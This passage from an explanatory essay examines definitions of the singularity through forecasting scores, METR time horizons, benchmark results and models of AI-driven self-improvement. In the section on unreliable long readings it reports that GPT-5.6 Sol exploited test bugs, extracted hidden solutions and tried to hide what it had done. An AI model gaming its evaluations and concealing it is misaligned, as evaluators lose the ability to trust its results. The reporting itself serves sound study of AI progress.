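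The method requires knowing what the agent wants, and a superintelligence has no equivalent of the rules of chess to define its goal. Bostrom answered that its builders would choose its values, so a forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold and work out what world each would lead to. He allowed that a serious mistake could give the machine values that nobody intended, which would make the list much less useful. He also conceded that knowing the goal might not help much, since it's hard to compute what a universe with the most possible pleasure would look like.

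**Physical limits still hold.** The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that a forecast is useful if it rules something out. For example, no machine, however intelligent, should be able to send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. People can therefore learn more about the limits of future technology without knowing what that technology will be. Vinge accepted that such examples show some goals are out of reach. Nielsen admitted that these limits may not be the interesting ones, and he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about future politics or economics.

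Physics also limits prediction. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that a forecaster who knew a ball's starting position to the width of an atom could predict its path to within a centimetre for fewer than 12 bounces. Over those bounces the error grows roughly a hundred-million-fold. At that rate, a measurement a hundred times more precise would add at most about three bounces. A superintelligence would face the same limit, so some of the future is unpredictable however intelligent the forecaster is.

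**The comparison with animals has weaknesses.** Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they lack a general ability to handle abstract ideas, whereas humans have this ability and could follow an explanation of minds unlike their own. Vinge replied that he had no decisive argument against this. When the debate continued on a mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney pointed out that even insects predict people well enough for their own purposes. A butterfly avoids humans as it would any large animal, and a louse lives off them successfully, though neither knows what a human is thinking. By analogy, people might predict the parts of superhuman behaviour that matter to them. They could still be harmed in ways they did not foresee, just as a butterfly cannot foresee pesticides.

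Bostrom (1997) noted in *Re: Black Goo* that if the singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, it depends on who is predicting and when. It would vanish for anyone who found a meaningful prediction about what comes after, even if the event looked like a singularity in every other way. Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" for this reason, because a horizon is relative to an observer and moves as the observer does. People in 2040 may be able to predict as far ahead as people can today. In that case every generation would have its own horizon, and this definition would not give the singularity a fixed date.

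### Measuring the horizon

Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, pointed out that prediction has always been harder the further ahead one looks. This definition therefore requires a date, S, such that forecasts made before S about times after S are harder than their lead time alone would explain.

An observer could look for such a date by scoring forecasts. The *Brier score* is the mean squared error of probability forecasts. For each yes-or-no question, the scorer takes the probability that the forecaster gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The average over all questions is the score, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Skill compares a forecaster with guessing:

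skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ Brier score of guessing)

Suppose a forecaster gives four events probabilities of 80%, 80%, 60% and 30%, and only the first two happen. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, which average about 0.13, so the skill is about 0.47. Skill is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for guesses. The *prediction horizon* is the lead time at which skill falls to 0.

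The numbers in the next table are also invented. A panel makes forecasts in three different years, on questions where half the events happen, so guessing scores 0.25.

| Lead time | Brier score, forecasts made in year 0 | Made in year 5 | Made in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 10 years | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 15 years | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

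The horizon is 15 years at first, then 10, then 5, so it ends at year 15 in all three cases. Hanson's special date would look like this in the data, because the horizon would shrink by one year for every year that passed. If the horizon moved forward as time passed, the three columns would be identical. If the world were becoming steadily more complicated, the horizon might shrink without always ending at the same date.

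This measurement has several practical problems. A ten-year forecast takes ten years to score. The questions have to be about equally hard each year, or the table will reflect the question writers' choices rather than how predictable events are. Overconfident forecasters can also score worse than guessing on events that a more cautious person could have predicted. Finally, a panel can only answer the questions that someone thought to ask, so if superhuman minds produced things nobody had imagined, the panel could keep a good Brier score on its old questions while missing most of what mattered.

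### What the forecasting records show

No published record yet fills in a table like this one for AI, but some forecasts can already be checked against results. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%, more than four years early.

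That score comes from a single set of problems from the third quarter of 2025. The test's problems keep changing, and systems may do worse on later sets, though the final answer to the survey question can't now be lower than 33%. The institute also found in 2025 that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

These look like ordinary errors, all in the same direction. Forecasters who are always too low can raise their estimates and recover much of their skill. Past a true horizon, that correction wouldn't help because nobody would know which way to adjust. A few misses on tests also aren't enough to tell whether the horizon is shrinking. That would require scores at several lead times from several different years.

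Forecasts of when general AI will arrive are even harder to use. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when the institute's panelists expected AGI. Nobody can yet score those dates, or the median dates on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. A change in the median shows that forecasters learned something or changed their minds, which happens on ordinary questions too. A long drift in one direction would suggest that they were reacting too slowly to the evidence. A better sign of a shrinking horizon would be individual forecasts that each covered a wider and wider range of years even as evidence accumulated.

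AI systems now make forecasts themselves, which is relevant to the claim that only humans will lose the ability to predict. The institute updated ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasting, in October 2025. *How well can large language models predict the future*, published with the update, opens with two predictions of when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the median member of the public fell from 2nd to 22nd place on the test in about a year. GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, where lower is better, and the superforecasters had 0.081.

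According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the best standard models in May 2026 were close to Metaculus's community prediction, which combines the forecasts of all its users, but far behind the site's professional forecasters. That comparison leaves out systems built specially for forecasting, which may do better. A commenter on the institute's post objected that it compares a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters, and a group's median usually beats most of its members. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes the institute's summary of when superforecasters expect AI to beat them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.

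If AI forecasters become more accurate than the best human forecasters and share their results, people who use them could predict further ahead. We can't tell from existing scores whether this will happen, because a system from 2025 can't yet have a track record on five-year questions. There would still be limits on predicting systems like pinball, and it would still be hard to predict an AI system more capable than the one making the forecast.

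Forecasts about AI may also go wrong for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. A small mistake about a fast growth rate soon makes a forecast badly wrong. If something doubles every four months and a forecaster thinks it doubles every six, the forecast for two years out will be too low by a factor of four. A forecaster who expects an economy to grow by 2% a year when it grows by 3% will be off by only about 2% over the same period. AI companies can also change their spending or plans in response to the forecasts.

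A better test of Vinge's claim would therefore compare forecasts about AI with forecasts about elections, trade or disease made equally far ahead. If only the AI forecasts got worse, this would suggest that one technology had become hard to predict. Vinge's claim is about human affairs as a whole, so if it is right, forecasts on the other subjects should also get worse as AI systems come to influence them.

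## Is it the point where machines become smarter than people?

Vinge expected forecasts to fail because minds better than ours would be making the discoveries. Under a simpler definition, meaning D in Sandberg's list, the singularity is the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, whether or not forecasts fail. Machines could meet this definition even while improving slowly. But to apply it, someone has to decide how far ahead the machines must be and which test would show it.

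### Chalmers's ladder

The philosopher David Chalmers named three levels of machine intelligence in a 2010 article on the singularity. AI has human-level intelligence, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far above that human as that human is above a mouse. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes AI++ as "incomprehensibly more intelligent than humans". Chalmers argued that people will build AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something stops the process.

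The step from AI to AI+ assumes that people can extend the method that produced AI. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the method to get a superhuman child. Chalmers thought machine learning would be different, because soon after it produced AI, people could improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer. Walsh doubts this. He argues that learning to do a task better is much easier than learning to learn better, and that a learning algorithm often reaches a limit on a task that tuning can't raise.

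The step from AI+ to AI++ assumes that a more intelligent designer can build a proportionately more intelligent machine. If each generation is 10% more capable than the one that built it, the 25th is almost eleven times as capable as the starting point. But if each gain is half the size of the one before, as in Walsh's example of diminishing returns, a first gain of 10% would lead to a total gain of at most 20%, however many generations followed, and machines would stay at AI+ without reaching AI++.

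Chalmers also listed obstacles, which Hutter summarizes. Some are structural, such as diminishing returns or a limit on how intelligent anything can be. Others, such as a disaster or a decision not to build AI++, would prevent it from being built even if it were possible. Both thought a lack of inclination to build it was the most likely obstacle, though Hutter didn't think it very likely.

The choice of level matters for the definition. Vinge's superhuman intelligence corresponds to AI+, which could arrive even if the second assumption is false.

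### Overtaking without acceleration

Machines don't need to improve themselves to overtake people. In Sandberg's linear takeover, progress is steady and only looks like a surge. He quotes Vinge's remark that "Yes, but only briefly" is probably the best answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans.

Tests can produce the same illusion. Suppose that machines gain two points a year, as in the earlier example, and that all the tasks on a test have a difficulty of 100, the middle of the human range. A machine with ability Y solves each one with probability

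P = 1/(1 + e^(−(Y − 100)/2))

A machine at 90 solves 0.7% of the tasks. Five years later, at 100, it solves half of them, and after another five years it solves 99.3%. The score barely moves for decades before this rise and levels off afterwards because almost no tasks are left to solve.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how steep such a rise can be. The test puts the player into small, unfamiliar games without instructions. Humans can solve all of them, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The best AI score was 0.50% in March 2026 and 62.7% in September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the test with the foundation's standard software. The same model scored 99.9% with software that managed its working memory in a way OpenAI had designed. So whether it had reached the human level depends partly on how much of the surrounding software counts as part of the machine. We also can't tell from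 this rise whether AI progress sped up in 2026, because steady progress through the range the test covers would produce a similar rise.

ARC-AGI-3 compares machines with ordinary people on tasks those people find manageable, while Humanity's Last Exam compares them with specialists across many fields. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the exam, a set of about 2,500 questions, in 2025. Specialists wrote the questions at the edge of their own fields, so no single person could answer most of them. A machine could therefore outscore every individual human on the exam while still doing worse than the relevant specialists in each field. A score of 60% would be below human level on ARC-AGI-3 but far above any individual's score on Humanity's Last Exam.

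### METR's time horizon

Both tests stop being informative once machines reach the top. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tried to avoid this by measuring ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's *time horizon* as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time human experts take, not the time the AI system takes.

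METR began with three sets of tasks, nearly all of them in software. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the two extremes. One set has 66 single steps of a developer's work that last between 1 and 30 seconds, and another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Human experts work through tasks against the clock. Training a simple classifier takes them about 45 minutes, for example, and training a robust image model takes about four hours. Each AI model then attempts each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

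odds of success = (h/t)^k

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

The 80% horizon, the task length at which the odds of success are four to one, is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply that k is about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by a third. If the curve also holds for shorter tasks, the model's 95% horizon was about two minutes.

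Most headlines use the 50% figure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls that a low bar because the main problem with these systems has been reliability. His objection is fair when the 50% horizon is used to test whether machines have caught up with people, since an accountant who got half of all tax returns wrong would soon lose the job. The objection is weaker when the horizon is used to track progress, because the 80% horizon has risen at a similar rate.

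The table gives the 50% horizon for some leading models. The first five rows come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last two from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
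| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | Between 11.3 and over 270 hours |

### Why the long readings are unreliable

To estimate a model's 50% point, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. The best models of 2026 solved many of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate that point. Only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

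The human times are also less reliable than the chart suggests. METR (2026) reports that it measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR did time were a small, biased sample drawn from its own peers. If those people were unusually slow or fast for professionals, every horizon on the chart would shift.

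GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to measure because it exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats those runs, and METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of what the model can do.

A deeper objection is that human time may not measure difficulty at all. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, says that an otherwise careful study wrongly assumes it does. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption by re-analysing the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but outside that range it rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore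 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human time thus tracks difficulty for AI, but unevenly, so equal steps on METR's chart can represent unequal gains in ability.

METR's chart also has no line marked "human level", so the threshold has to be chosen. Marcus points out that a software engineer may oversee projects that take months or years, so either a working month (about 167 hours) or a working year (about 2,000 hours) could be defended. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, they would pass the one-year mark about 14 months after the one-month mark. If it doubles every seven months, which was METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025, the gap would be a little over two years.

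### Newer tests and messier work

In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

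These results bear on a long-standing complaint that a model can do well on the chart's tasks and still struggle in a workplace. A computer could score all of the original tasks, and few had a penalty for mistakes or required working with anyone else. In a workplace, people may not agree on what needs doing or whether it was done well.

OpenAI's internal figures suggest that this gap is large. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The task length at which the agents succeeded half the time was therefore somewhere around two hours, while METR had put it at 12 hours or more for the best models several months earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues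 that the gap is also widening, because the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on its internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI estimates both the success rates and the task lengths, and its tasks have a context that METR's lack. Even so, anyone who claims that machines match people on day-long tasks needs to specify the kind of task.

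On 2 November, the research firm SemiAnalysis published an even harder test, GDPx, which gives agents up to eight hours for realistic assignments in 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the assignments and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores by blocking work in areas such as biology and cyber security, so the test partly measures what companies allow their models to do.

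Tests can also reward consistency directly. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and claims that it answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet-analysis test correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). If every question were equally hard, a model would need a 91% chance of being right on each attempt to get that score. This kind of scoring is closer to what an employer means by "can do the job" than a 50% horizon is.

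### Two attempts at a single number

In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) offer what they call a formal metric for the distance to the singularity. They list nine abilities that general AI would need, including learning, creativity and the initiative to find interesting problems, and give each a starting probability of 50%. They then go through seven milestones, such as Deep Blue's chess victory and IBM Watson's 2011 win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and use Bayes' theorem to raise the probability of each ability that a milestone seems to support.

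For learning, an AI system that taught itself an Atari game raises the probability from 50% to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, multiplies those odds by about 5.7, which raises the probability to 98%. The metric is the average of the nine probabilities, which is 83%.

The inputs to Bayes' theorem are the researchers' own guesses, and the list of evidence contains only successes, so nothing on it could have lowered the result. The averaging is also hard to justify. Two of the abilities have no evidence and stay at 50%, and a third reaches only 60%. If general AI needs all nine abilities, and they are independent, the probabilities should be multiplied, which gives about 14%. Lara and colleagues say that the 83% doesn't yield a date, so it doesn't measure how far away general AI is.

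Translated, a translation company in Rome, has a better measurement of a narrower ability. Its *time to edit* is the average number of seconds per word that professional translators spend correcting a machine's translation. In 2022 the company reported that this had fallen from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to about 2. Correcting another professional's translation takes about 1 second per word. A straight line through the two machine figures reaches 1 second around 2027, and the company presented this as a sign that the singularity was near.

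This measure meets the requirements for a usable criterion better than most, but it covers only one skill. Translated argues that translation is so close to general intelligence that a machine that masters it must have most other abilities too, and the evidence since then counts against this. Language models write fluent text in dozens of languages but still score zero on GDPx's legal assignments. The curve also can't show machines surpassing people, because an editor needs time to read even a perfect translation.

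### Is the human level special?

Walsh asks why anything should happen when machines reach human intelligence in particular. Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they had supposed, and he expects AI to show the same. Human intelligence also varies, so the threshold could be the intelligence of the average person or of the cleverest who ever lived. Defenders of the threshold reply that humans are the only creatures able to design new intelligence. Walsh thinks this reply is circular, because nobody knows yet whether humans are clever enough to build a machine that can start a runaway process.

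His argument works against the claim that human level is a tipping point, but it doesn't show that human level is an arbitrary benchmark. People care whether machines can do their jobs, win arguments with them or escape their control, and each of these depends on how machines compare with people.

Walsh's other objection, that exponential growth in intelligence depends on the choice of scale, is weaker against this definition than against those based on growth. Stretching or squeezing the scale can change the shape of the curve without changing the date when machines overtake people. If a machine scores 120 and the best human scores 110, the machine still has the higher score when we take the logarithm of both.

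The definition also assumes that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent, because "there is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". In their view, human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs and goals, while a language model has been trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes and has no stake in anything. Such a model drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but fails at things any child can do.

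AI performance varies widely even within a single profession. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Averaging those figures would require weights, and different weights would give different dates for when machines become smarter than people. Chalmers had seen this problem and tried to avoid it by arguing that many abilities go together with intelligence and might rise with it, though his list of obstacles includes the possibility that they don't.

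Machines' uneven abilities also undermine the idea of a linear takeover, because machines can cross the human range quickly only if there is a single range to cross. They passed the best human chess player in 1997, but nearly thirty years later they still couldn't design an evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use.

### Requiring superiority at everything

A definition doesn't need a single scale of intelligence if it requires machines to surpass people at every intellectual activity, as Good's original definition of an ultraintelligent machine does. Nobody then has to decide how much skill at chess should count compared with skill at poetry.

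If machines overtake people at different tasks in different years, a definition that requires them to surpass people at every task gives a later date than one that requires only some. Suppose there are ten tasks, and machines master the first in 2020 and another every three years. They will have mastered five by 2032, eight by 2041 and all ten by 2047. Adding one very hard task to the list could delay the final date by decades without changing what machines can do in the meantime.

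If machines have a 90% chance of surpassing people at each of ten tasks by some date, and the chances are independent, the chance that they surpass people at all ten is 35%. With fifty tasks, it is about 0.5%. Abilities tend to improve together, so the true figures would be higher, but a longer list of tasks still makes the definition harder to meet.

Marcus has a list of this kind from a bet he made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived. Marcus then wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not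 reached the Singularity* that AI could do "no more than two" of the tasks.

Marcus has bet money on the outcome, and his count may already be out of date. Late in November the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic had then cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the report holds up, the task about proofs looks close to done, and Brundage could argue that the result also meets the task requiring a Nobel-level discovery. The same post describes AI systems as still remarkably bad at writing, and One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) says the same of long-form work, so the books and screenplays on the list look further off.

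A machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but not write a good novel would fail Good's test. It might still change science, the economy and the design of its successors long before it passed. Requiring machines to outperform people at every task gives a clear answer to whether they have overtaken people, but they would probably meet that standard only after much of the upheaval that "singularity" was meant to describe.

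## Is it the point where AI takes over its own development?

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that are good at designing machines, but they don't have to be good at other tasks, such as writing novels. Good thought an explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, but it might not if each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

People who expect AI to take over its own development may mean any of three things. *Contribution* means AI systems do some of the work of AI research. *Crossover*, Bostrom's term, is the point after which a system's progress comes mainly from AI work rather than human work. *Self-acceleration* means each gain brings the next one sooner, even without more staff or computers.

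The phrase "recursive self-improvement" doesn't make clear which of these someone means. In a research note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham collected the ways people use it. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply it to any feedback from AI models to better models. Others use it only for faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that builds its own successor without human help, a stricter condition than crossover.

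Each criterion can be met without the next. When engineers copied snippets of code from early chatbots, AI was contributing to their work, but people still did most of it. A laboratory with only AI researchers would be past the crossover, yet its progress could slow every year. Progress can also speed up before AI does all the work, if AI makes human researchers productive enough. METR (2026) criticized one of Anthropic's risk reports for overlooking this possibility.

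### When the loop speeds itself up

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue in Good's argument as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional ability results when a mind uses its abilities to improve minds.

A simple model makes this question exact. Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that when A doubles, the same ability takes half as much computing power to train. Let C be all the research that anyone has done so far, and suppose that

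A = C^r

The exponent r measures how strongly A grows with the total stock of research. To double A, that stock has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which is 2.38 if r is 0.8, 2 if r is 1, and 1.78 if r is 1.2. Each doubling also takes that many times as much new research as the one before.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers, and that better software makes them proportionately more productive. Each time A doubles, they get through twice as much research a month. The time each doubling takes, as a multiple of the one before, is therefore

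2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the rest go as follows.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 4.2 months | Infinite after about 9 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Exponential growth |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17.0 months | 57 months | Grows for ever, more and more slowly |

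So the loop speeds itself up if r is above 1. This boundary corresponds to φ = 1 in the growth equation x' = g·x^φ, because φ equals 2 − 1/r in this model. Solomonoff's model of an AI research community had no such boundary because he assumed that problems never get harder.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition by comparing the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder. The result is a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. An AI company could cross that threshold at any level of capability, and before anyone noticed progress speeding up. With r = 1.2, for example, progress is already accelerating, but the second doubling is only five or six weeks shorter than the first, a difference that a few late product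 launches could hide.

Conversely, progress can be very fast without a runaway loop. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a model with r = 0.7 in which AI makes three and a half years of progress in the first year after fully automating the research, without any additional computing power.

As a rough example, suppose that software doubles every 12 months with human researchers, and that handing the work to AI multiplies the amount of research by ten. The next doubling takes 1.2 months. With r = 0.7, each doubling then takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so five of them fit into the first year. The first eight improve software 256-fold in less than three years, when the old pace would have given a factor of about eight. The ninth takes 13 months, which is slower than the old human pace. People living through those years would probably call this an explosion,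 though it never meets the self-acceleration criterion because each doubling takes longer than the one before.

### What past progress suggests about r

In most fields, research gets harder as the field advances. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate. The important question for AI is whether its own gains can supply that growing effort.

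They estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A in the model above) by the growth rate of research effort, with both rates expressed as logarithms. They take efficiency to have tripled each year. Staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the chip supply about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort has also tripled each year. That gives r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1, exactly on the boundary.

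Little can be concluded from this, because published estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. The next table gives r for each estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, under their assumption that effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r | Doubling that follows one of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.37 | 39 months |
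| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 0.83 | 13.8 months |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.00 | 12 months |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 11.0 months |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.10 | 8.4 months |

The estimates for initial training probably understate r because they compare progress in one stage of development with research effort across all stages. The estimates for all stages might overstate r if effort has grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such growth would raise the effort figure. We therefore can't tell from the historical record whether r is above or below 1. That record also comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, and r could change once AI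 does it.

### Computers, data and other bottlenecks

The model assumes that AI systems do twice as much research whenever their software doubles. This is doubtful because research requires experiments, which need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A laboratory with ten times as many AI researchers but no more computers might have ten times as many ideas without being able to test them any faster.

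If doubling the software raises the amount of useful research by only 41% (a factor of √2), the loop speeds itself up only when r is above 2. With r = 1.2, successive doublings now take longer, at 12, 15.1 and 19.0 months, whereas they were getting shorter under the earlier assumption.

Researchers don't yet know how far better thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their findings were inconclusive. If AI systems become much better at choosing which experiments to run, they would make more progress with the same computers.

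Better algorithms may also be useful only with bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements helped large models more than small ones. In the extreme case, if a company stopped adding computing power, new algorithms would eventually stop improving its models, however many its AI researchers invented. A shortage of data could limit progress in the same way, since some researchers think that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better training data.

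AI might also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 50 times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.02, so the whole process is less than twice as efficient, and further work on the cheaper step can't help much. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls at a part that AI can't improve.

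In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert makes a broader case of this kind. He accepts that AI models will become central to their own development. But he forecasts that friction will offset the gains, since adding more AI agents to a problem leads to more loss and repetition, and that progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential. In their note, Whitfill and Cunningham of METR review the possible bottlenecks and don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

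### How much of the work AI already does

AI clearly contributes to AI research. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

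Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also tests whether Claude can improve things by experiment. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left and doesn't carry over to real training. The comparison between models is still fair because they all had the same task.

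In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem, finding out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

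Judgment is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the human or the model had the better idea. The best model's idea was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human's choice was poor. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' ideas were judged better only about 20% of the time. The test shows that newer models are improving, but not that Claude's judgment is better than a researcher's.

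In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes its scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

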